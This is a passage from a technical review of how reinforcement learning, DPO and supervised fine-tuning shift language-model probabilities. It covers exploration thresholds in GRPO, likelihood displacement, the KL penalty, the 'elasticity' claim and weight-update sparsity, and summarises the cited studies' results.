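where $\mu$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. The reward often comes from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is right. If all responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group teaches nothing.

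Dividing by $\sigma_r$ gives rare successes more weight. If one response out of 16 succeeds, its advantage is 3.9 and the others each have an advantage of −0.26. But the division can't help until a success appears. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) notes that a response with probability $p$ appears in a group of $G$ responses with probability $1 - (1-p)^G$, which is at most $Gp$. If the preferred response has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and each group has 16 responses, it appears in about one group in 625.

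A single appearance is usually not enough. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many are needed. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on text games in which a key usually opens a chest. On some chests the key never works but a hammer does, so after two failures the hammer is the better choice. The researchers controlled how often the models tried the hammer after two failures by changing the training games.

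The best predictor of success was the expected number of groups, over a whole run, with at least one winning response that used the new action. A tenth of the runs learned to switch tools when this number was 10, half when it was about 35, and nine tenths when it was 80. The next table applies the figure of 35 to a single preference, with groups of 16.

| Probability of a preferred response | Groups with at least one | Visits needed for 35 such groups |
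|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 43 |
| 1% | 15% | 236 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 2,200 |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 22,000 |

The threshold depends on the learning rate, the optimizer and the size of the model, so the last column is only a rough guide. It also assumes a constant probability, but an unsuccessful run can lower that probability. When the switch appeared in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer in the training games, none of 90 runs learned it, and training cut its already small probability by between a quarter and a half. With four to eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs at the 1-in-232 level learned it.

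For the same total number of attempts, 9 of 10 runs succeeded with groups of 4 or 16, but only 1 of 10 succeeded with groups of 256. Smaller groups worked better because a second success in the same group adds little.

Reinforcement learning can teach a preference on prompts where the preferred response never appeared during training, if that response belongs to a skill that succeeds often enough on other prompts. Most runs learned either all nine tested rules or none. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one rule during training, yet its probability of switching to that tool on that rule rose by 93 percentage points.

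### Partial credit and hints

A reward that gives partial credit can guide the policy towards a response it initially never writes. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained models to produce a particular film quotation. When only the complete quotation earned a reward, Qwen2 7B, which started with a probability of about 3.5 percent of producing it, made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it. Qwen3 1.7B, which started at about 0.5 percent, did not learn it. When the reward instead measured how close the text was to the quotation, models could learn it even from a negligible starting probability.

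A reward model also gives every response a graded score, so RLHF may have an advantage here over training with right-or-wrong rewards. But the scores must rise as responses get closer to the finished answer. If the reward model favours only the finished answer, the policy again has no signal to guide its improvement.

Where no such path exists, more exploration within ordinary reinforcement learning may not be enough. In *POPE* (2026), Qwen3-4B-Instruct eventually earned a reward on about 6 percent of a set of hard problems, and methods that encouraged more varied tokens did not make the rest solvable. Giving the model the beginning of a solution as a hint works better. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) reports that such hints raised a model's average reward on hard mathematics problems from 0.09 with no hint to 0.79 with the longest one.

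A model can also use hints to write its own training examples. In *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026), reinforcement learning rarely taught a model to solve types of physics problem that it had failed in all 64 initial attempts. The researchers then had the model write solutions with the right formula in the prompt, and trained it on those solutions with the formula removed from the prompt. This warm-up added 33 percentage points.

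### When correct answers stagnate

Sampling a preferred response doesn't guarantee that it becomes more likely. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, had three small models write eight answers to each question in a mathematics set. For each question with both right and wrong answers, they made one GRPO update from the same starting parameters. On some questions, the correct answers became less likely or only barely more likely, which the researchers call lazy likelihood displacement.

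GRPO's penalty on wrong answers was usually what held back the correct ones. When the researchers removed that penalty, the correct answers gained much more on most of the affected questions. The wrong answers were often nearly right, or had the right result in the wrong format, but GRPO penalizes every token in a wrong answer equally.

Suppose six of eight answers are correct. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73, so the advantages sum to zero. If all eight begin with the same step, the net push on that step is zero. If only three correct answers and both wrong ones begin with it, the net push is 3 × 0.58 − 2 × 1.73 = −1.73. The step becomes less likely, and the three correct answers lose probability at that point. This may be appropriate, since answers with that opening succeed 60 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent overall. But if the error comes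 later in the wrong answers, training has penalized a good step.

As in DPO, overlapping hidden embeddings spread the penalty to tokens that the answers don't share. Deng, Ren and colleagues extended the theory behind the CHES score to groups of answers. In two models, five or six of the ten most affected questions were also among the ten with the highest scores, compared with about two expected by chance.

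One remedy reduces the penalty on the tokens in wrong answers that most affect the correct answers. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score on five mathematics tests from 41.1 to 41.9 percent, mostly because the model solved one more problem on a 30-question test. Removing the penalty on wrong answers lowered the score to 39.8 percent, so penalizing them also helps.

Displacement can become much worse in models that use tools. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models to answer questions with a search engine. The probability of correct responses first stagnated, then fell steadily between steps 60 and 120 while the reward was still rising. After step 120, the probability dropped sharply and training collapsed. Late in the run, about 60 percent of wrong responses began with a search that found the right documents,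 so GRPO was penalizing many good searches.

A penalty on falling likelihoods prevented the collapse. It raised average scores over plain GRPO by 45 percent for a 3B model and 37 percent for a 7B model. This supports the proposed cause, but such a penalty also limits how far the policy moves, which could itself stabilize training.

### Squeezing among good answers

Reinforcement learning can lower the probability of a good response even without any overlap. Suppose a policy gives one correct answer a probability of 0.6, another correct answer 0.1 and a wrong answer 0.3. The average reward is 0.7, so by the formula above the three logits change in proportion to +0.18, +0.03 and −0.21. After normalization, the log-probabilities change by +0.132 for the common correct answer, −0.018 for the rare one and −0.258 for the wrong one, times the step size. The rare correct answer loses probability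 even though its logit rises, because the common one's logit rises much more.

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that GRPO can concentrate a policy on one of three equally correct tokens, even when all three start with the same probability. The share of correct answers remained high. If $y_w$ is one of several good responses, reinforcement learning may therefore improve the policy's answers while making $y_w$ less likely.

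Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPS* that squeezing limits exploration in reinforcement learning. Their method alternates GRPO with short stages that train the model to imitate a sample of its own earlier responses, with an emphasis on unlikely ones. They measured pass@128, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 128 attempts. The table shows averages over the five competition tests they report, and the ranges cover training sets of 3,000, 5,000 and 10,000 problems.

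| Model | Before training | After GRPO | After SPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 40.0% | 36.0–37.3% | 42.0–45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.7% | 47.3–50.7% | 48.7–51.3% |

GRPO reduced the range of problems that the small model could solve but greatly increased it for the larger one, so squeezing does not always reduce the range of problems a policy can solve. Huo and colleagues suggest that the smaller model starts with more concentrated predictions. SPS consistently helped the small model, but its results for the 7B model were close to GRPO's.

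Long supervised fine-tuning can also narrow the distribution from which reinforcement learning starts. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B for between 1 and 5.8 epochs before GRPO. Longer fine-tuning raised the initial success rate from 15 to 19 percent but lowered the peak pass@10 during GRPO from 81 to 48 percent. When the success rate is below 8.3 percent, more than half of the groups of eight responses contain no success, and the model fine-tuned the longest fell below that rate early in GRPO.

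A more thorough test after training showed a much smaller gap, with pass@10 at 60 percent for the shortest fine-tuning and 55 percent for the longest. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, which started with success rates above 35 percent, showed no such reversal. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore make reinforcement learning possible by getting the model to succeed occasionally, but too much of it can remove the variety that reinforcement learning needs.

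### The pull of the KL penalty

If training does make a preferred response more likely, the KL penalty counteracts the increase. It in effect subtracts $\beta \log \rho(y)$ from the response's reward, where $\rho(y)$ is again the policy's probability divided by the reference model's. If a response's probability has risen from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the penalty subtracts 0.46, which cancels nearly half of a reward advantage of 1.

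Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Policy Optimization*, object that the KL penalty also discourages the policy from becoming more confident in correct answers. When the policy makes a mistake, their method instead moves probability back towards the reference model's other likely tokens. They report gains of up to 6 percent in single-attempt accuracy over GRPO with a KL penalty. The method restores probability only to the reference model's top choices, so it can't help a response whose tokens have very low probability under the reference model.

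Some GRPO runs omit the KL penalty, including those by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues and most of those by Aphale and Liu. The starting model still influences which pairs such a run can reach, because it determines what the policy samples at first. When Aphale and Liu did add the penalty, it did not rescue their overtrained model.

### On-policy and off-policy training compared

DPO can also train on the policy's own responses, so researchers can test the effect of the data's source without changing the algorithm. *CroCo* (2026) trained EuroLLM-9B with DPO on its own responses, then repeated the whole procedure with responses from a different model, aya-3B. EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings with its own responses, but with aya-3B's, its scores rose by at most 1.7 points and often barely changed or fell slightly.

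The researchers attribute the difference to the source of the responses rather than their quality. But aya-3B is a smaller model and may write worse responses, so testing them only on EuroLLM-9B can't rule out quality. The researchers also trained aya-3B on its own responses, and it improved in 11 of 14 settings, which shows that those responses could be useful to aya-3B itself. The experiment measured task scores, not how many pairs changed order.

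The reward models in the first table provide another controlled comparison. With the same prompts and label source, training on the policy's own responses raised accuracy on those responses from 58.7 to 66.0 percent and doubled the reward variance, but lowered accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses. On-policy pairs therefore teach the distinctions that matter for the policy's current responses, but can leave the original pairs less well learned.

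Fixed pairs also can't cover every mistake a model makes. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) points out that some errors arise only when a model continues its own text. DPO on a fixed dataset may teach the model to rank the recorded responses better without correcting these errors, whereas on-policy training can sample and penalize them.

### Which stuck pairs can on-policy training free?

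On-policy training is most promising when the rejected kind of answer is common, the preferred kind appears at least occasionally, and the reward model clearly separates them. The policy then samples both, and lowering the probability of a common answer causes less squeezing than lowering that of a rare one.

Whether reinforcement learning can teach the VPN pair from HH-RLHF depends on what counts as learning it. The policy will almost never write the recorded 150-word reply verbatim. But if it offers some further advice in 5 percent of its responses, a group of 16 contains at least one such response 56 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning could then make helpful advice much more common. The recorded reply might still remain far less likely than "You're welcome.", in which case the pair would still be wrong by ranking accuracy.

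On-policy training almost never samples a preferred response that depends on knowledge or a method the model doesn't already use in its samples. DPO and supervised fine-tuning have an advantage on these pairs because the dataset supplies the response. A supervised stage or hints can make such responses likely enough for reinforcement learning to sample them.

Sampling doesn't settle contradictory preferences either. If raters split evenly between two kinds of answer, an accurate Bradley-Terry reward model gives both the same score. Even if the policy samples both in every group, it has no reward difference to learn from.

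## Do earlier training and small updates hold the model in place?

SimPO's loss has no reference model, and some GRPO runs have no KL penalty. In both cases, the policy still starts from a trained model and gets only limited further training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest setting for studying these two constraints because its loss has neither a reference model nor a rejected response.

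### What supervised fine-tuning teaches about a pair

SFT on a preferred response uses the gradient described earlier, the predicted probabilities minus the target. Each step therefore raises the logit of the token that appears in the response and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability.

Suppose each response in the earlier example pair is a single token, and a third token stands for all other text. The table compares one SFT step with a step that pushes $y_w$ up and $y_l$ down equally, as DPO does.

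| Update, step size 1 | y_w | y_l | Other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| SFT on y_w | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| y_w up, y_l down | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.86 |

The SFT step makes the rejected response more likely because it pushes down hardest on whatever was most probable. The margin still improves, from −2.30 to −1.12, and a second step makes $y_w$ slightly more likely than the rejected response. SFT can therefore reverse the ranking of a pair, but only by making $y_w$ likely.

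With longer responses, SFT has even less direct effect on $y_l$. After the two responses diverge, SFT trains the model only in contexts from $y_w$, so the probabilities of later tokens in $y_l$ change only through shared parameters. Those tokens may well become more likely, since Ren and Sutherland found that responses similar to the preferred one gained probability early in SFT.

### The training budget

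Most runs use the optimizer Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, so multiplying the whole loss by ten hardly changes the steps. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) gives a typical limit on a weight's movement per step of about the learning rate, and a worst-case limit of about ten times that. Multiplying the typical limit by the number of steps gives a rough limit on how far a weight can move over a whole run.

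| Run | Learning rate | Steps | Budget per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one epoch | 0.0000005 | 500 | 0.00025 |
| GRPO on mathematics | 0.000003 | 400 | 0.0012 |
| SFT on 1,920 questions | 0.00001 | 240 | 0.0024 |

The first row uses the learning rate from Yuan and colleagues' DPO runs and assumes 500 steps. Actual movement is usually smaller, because learning rates often decline during a run and successive steps partly cancel. But billions of weights move together, so tiny changes can add up to a large change in a response's log-probability.

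A single epoch also limits each pair's influence, because the pair appears in one batch and its gradient contributes to only one of the 500 steps. Whether the pair ends in the right order depends mostly on how the other 499 steps, which come from other pairs, affect it. More epochs would let each pair contribute to more steps, but in the runs of Chen, Malladi and colleagues, large gains in ranking came only after overfitting.

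### Facts the model doesn't know

Research on factual questions shows which examples a model fails to learn when training is limited. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on questions such as where a given town is located. Before fine-tuning, they asked the model each question with ten different prompts, and took its most likely answer and 16 random samples for each prompt. They labelled a fact unknown if none of these answers was correct.

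The model fitted unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on held-out questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had fitted most of the known facts and only a small fraction of the unknown ones. By 50 epochs, it had fitted every training example. So the model could learn the unknown facts, but a developer who stopped training when held-out accuracy peaked would have left most of them unlearned.

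Fitting unknown facts also made the model less accurate on other questions it had reliably answered before fine-tuning. When Gekhman and colleagues trained only on unknown facts, accuracy on those questions fell from 95.6 percent at the early stopping point to 55.8 percent after 50 epochs.

New facts are likely slower to learn because the model must store each one separately, whereas practice on some known facts helps it retrieve others. Weak gradients can't explain the slow learning, since the SFT gradient on a token is strongest when the token's probability is close to zero. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) finds that models also make overconfident wrong predictions about unfamiliar people, which take many fine-tuning steps to correct. Existing knowledge degrades during those steps, and mixing old facts into the training data only partly prevents this.

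Preference pairs may have the same problem when the preferred response depends on a new fact. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that their findings could apply to DPO, but they did not test this.

Larger weight changes don't necessarily mean the model has learned more. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave five Llama models one epoch of SFT on factual questions. When Llama 3 8B trained on facts it had never completed correctly, its test accuracy was 8.9 points lower with 1,920 examples than with 240.

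As the amount of training data grew, the fine-tuned model's token-level KL divergence from the pretrained model first fell, then rose sharply, especially for poorly known facts. Much of the change in the weights contributed nothing to the answers. When Ye and colleagues reset the weights that had changed most to their pretrained values, they could undo up to 90 percent of the updates without lowering accuracy on the training or test questions, and in some cases accuracy rose by more than 10 percent.

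### The elasticity claim

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose that pretraining continues to pull on the model, which they call elasticity. One part of elasticity is resistance, the model's tendency to keep its pretrained distribution. The other is rebound, which means that the further fine-tuning has moved the model from that distribution, the faster it returns.

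Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a compressor. The better a model predicts a text, the shorter the code needed to store it, so minimizing the training loss also minimizes the code length. They then treat all stages of training as the joint compression of several datasets, so the model's predictions are averages across the datasets, weighted by size. Suppose a polite opening has a probability of 10 percent in the pretraining data and 100 percent in the alignment data. If the pretraining data are 1,000 times larger, the combined prediction is only 10.1 percent.

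Ji and colleagues' theorem concerns adding a small third dataset to the mixture. If the pretraining data are $k$ times as large as the alignment data, the model's compression of the alignment data changes by about $k$ times as much as its compression of the pretraining data. They compare this to two springs in series, where the stiffer spring stretches less.

The main weakness of this argument is that fine-tuning doesn't fit such a mixture. It happens after pretraining, and its loss has no term for the pretraining data, so nothing in the SFT gradient would stop the polite opening at 10.1 percent.

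The proof also has an error. For a random text, let $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ be the probabilities under the three datasets, rescaled to have the same average. Let $l$ be the size of the third dataset relative to the second. The theorem tracks the averages of $X_1 \log \bar X$ and $X_2 \log \bar X$, where $\bar X = (kX_1 + X_2 + lX_3)/(k+1+l)$, and states that both rise with $l$. But at $l = 0$,

$$\frac{d}{dl}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(kX_1 + X_2)\log \bar X\big] = \mathbb{E}[X_3] - \frac{\mathbb{E}[kX_1 + X_2]}{k+1} = 0$$

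So $k$ times the first change plus the second change is zero, and the two must have opposite signs. The factor of $k$ is still correct, but the claim that the third dataset affects both in the same direction is wrong. The case for elasticity therefore depends on the experiments.

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues saved three checkpoints during one epoch of SFT and collected each one's responses to new prompts. They then trained earlier checkpoints on later checkpoints' responses, and later checkpoints on earlier checkpoints' responses. Training later checkpoints on earlier responses gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons across three models and three datasets. Some gaps were clear, such as 0.159 against 0.202, but others were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

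A lower loss could have causes other than the model returning to a preferred state. The lowest loss a model can reach depends on how varied the target text is, and different checkpoints may produce more or less varied text. The later checkpoint has also passed through the earlier one's state already, while the earlier checkpoint has to learn something new.

To test rebound, Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models trained on more first-stage examples began the second stage with better scores, but their scores fell faster. After the initial drop, the decline slowed. The pattern also appeared on film reviews when they used DPO for the second stage.

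The initial drop got steeper as the size of the Qwen model increased from 0.5 to 4 to 7 billion parameters. It also got steeper as TinyLlama's pretraining increased from 2 to 3 trillion tokens.

### Resistance to learning or ease of undoing?

The rebound experiments show that new training can quickly undo fine-tuning, which suggests that later training could reverse a preference pair the model had learned. They don't suggest that the model can't learn the pair, because a model that loses its safe behaviour after a few hundred unsafe examples is easy to change.

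*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extended elasticity from whole datasets to individual examples. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) derived elasticity from the SFT gradient. They split that gradient into a driving force, which comes from the training data, and a rebound force, which comes from the model's own predictions and opposes its current behaviour. The rebound force is stronger when the model's responses are less varied.

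They also found that models trained on harmful advice lost most of their harmful behaviour after a few steps of training on good advice, and that safe models quickly became unsafe when trained on unsafe answers. Models that had learned one fixed refusal sentence lost their safety faster than models trained on varied refusals.

This last result also held when the second stage used Alpaca, a general instruction dataset unrelated to safety. That is better evidence of a pull than the result with unsafe answers, which directly oppose the first stage's training. However, every model had trained on Alpaca before the experiment began, so the second stage reused data from that earlier training.

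Huang and colleagues then checked whether reversal had erased the first stage of training. They measured the log-probability of the original safe answers in models whose safety scores had fallen back to the baseline. In one set of Gemma-2-2B runs, it averaged −1.15 per token in models first given 128 steps of safety training and −1.04 in those given 1,024, compared with −1.38 in the starting model. Even the difference between the short and long runs amounts to about 11 nats over a 100-token answer. Models with more initial training also relearned the safe behaviour faster.

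A model that had simply returned to its pretrained state wouldn't show such traces. Models with the same behaviour score can assign very different probabilities to particular responses, so a model may behave as it did before training even though the margins on its training pairs have changed. Huang and colleagues studied only SFT and left DPO for future work.

The effect of pretraining volume could also be explained by fragility. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the weights of small models they had trained themselves. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pretraining. Random noise doesn't point back towards the pretrained state, so the longer-trained models were more fragile in general. Ji and colleagues' TinyLlama results could reflect this fragility instead of a stronger pull towards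 the pretrained state.

In the same study, OLMo-1B fine-tuned on Anthropic's HH data scored up to 3 percent lower on AlpacaEval after 3 trillion tokens of pretraining than after 2.3 trillion. This decline did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Smaller updates reduced the damage but also limited how much a model could learn.

Besides the amount of pretraining, the strength of weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights during pretraining, also affects later fine-tuning. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* that models pretrained with stronger weight decay improved more when fine-tuned. Some models that were worse after pretraining ended up better after fine-tuning.

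### How many weights change?

If small updates held the model in place, we might expect many weights not to move at all. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after different kinds of training, counting a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001.

| Training | Model | Weights unchanged |
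|---|---|---|
| DPO | Tulu 3 8B | 81.4% |
| DPO | Tulu 3 70B | 95.2% |
| SimPO | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 86.5% |
| GRPO | DeepSeekMath 7B | 68.5% |
| SFT on the model's own correct answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 91.2% |
| SFT on other data | Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% |
| DPO on unfamiliar responses | Zephyr 7B | 7.7% |

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that how many weights change depends mainly on how closely the training data match what the model already writes. Removing the KL penalty and gradient clipping made little difference in a GRPO variant, which left 69.8 percent of weights unchanged with them and 68.8 percent without them.

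A fixed threshold is a crude test of whether a weight has changed, since a change of 0.00001 is large for a tiny weight and negligible for a big one. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) uses a test that scales with each weight. By that test, SFT leaves 0.6 to 18.8 percent of weights unchanged and reinforcement learning leaves 36 to 92 percent unchanged. Reinforcement learning still leaves more weights unchanged, but the contrast is less uniform.

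Much of the sparsity comes from rounding. Many models store weights in BF16, a 16-bit format in which a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size disappears. For a weight of 0.02, that threshold is about 0.00008, the combined size of 26 steps in the same direction at a learning rate of 0.000003. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99 percent of weights in this format stayed the same from one step to the next, even though about 99 percent had nonzero gradients. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that the effect is weak in the more precise 32-bit format and strongest in an 8-bit one.

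Whether rounding prevents learning depends on how the software stores the weights. If it keeps only the BF16 values, rounding could erase all 26 of those small steps for a weight of 0.02. Standard mixed-precision training avoids this by keeping a 32-bit copy in which the steps accumulate. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated their training entirely in 32-bit precision. The sparsity disappeared but performance was identical, so rounding had not limited the model on those tasks.

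In another experiment, Mukherjee and colleagues identified the weights that DPO had changed, then repeated the run with all the others frozen. The training loss was lower than in the full run, and the average test score rose from 40.3 to 41.9 percent. Here too, leaving most weights unchanged evidently didn't stop the model from fitting its pairs.

Changing most of a model's weights doesn't guarantee better rankings either. DPO changed more than 90 percent of the weights in the Zephyr model in the table. But when Chen, Malladi and colleagues tested a DPO-trained Zephyr model, it ranked HH-RLHF pairs hardly better than it had before DPO, though it may never have trained on those pairs.

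### Staying close while learning the task

On-policy reinforcement learning tends to keep a model's behaviour close to its starting point even without a KL penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with either SFT or GRPO. At the same accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models kept much more of their performance on unrelated tests than the SFT models did.

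The KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task was the best predictor of forgetting. In a small image-classification experiment, it explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, while measures of weight change explained only 34 to 58 percent. For the language models, the KL divergence explained 71 percent.

GRPO differs from SFT in two ways that could account for this. It trains on the model's own responses, and it makes wrong responses less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these differences separately on the science task. A version of reinforcement learning that trained only on correct responses behaved like GRPO, while SimPO, which used rejected responses from another model, behaved like SFT. GRPO therefore kept the model close to its starting point because it trained on the model's own responses.

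SimPO shifted the model more here, whereas Meng and colleagues found that SimPO models stayed close to their starting point. Different data and learning rates may explain the difference, so dropping the reference model doesn't by itself determine how far a model moves.

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward converges to whichever always-passing policy is closest to the starting policy. If the policy can represent any distribution, the result is the starting policy with all failing responses removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled.

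This result shows when staying close to the starting model leaves a pair in the wrong order. Suppose the starting model gives $y_w$ a probability of 0.02, $y_l$ 0.18 and failing responses 0.80. If both $y_w$ and $y_l$ pass, the closest policy that always succeeds gives them probabilities of 0.10 and 0.90, so $y_l$ is still nine times as likely as $y_w$. If only $y_w$ passes, the closest such policy gives it all the probability. The pair is then in the right order, but the KL divergence from the starting model is 3.9 nats instead of 1.6.
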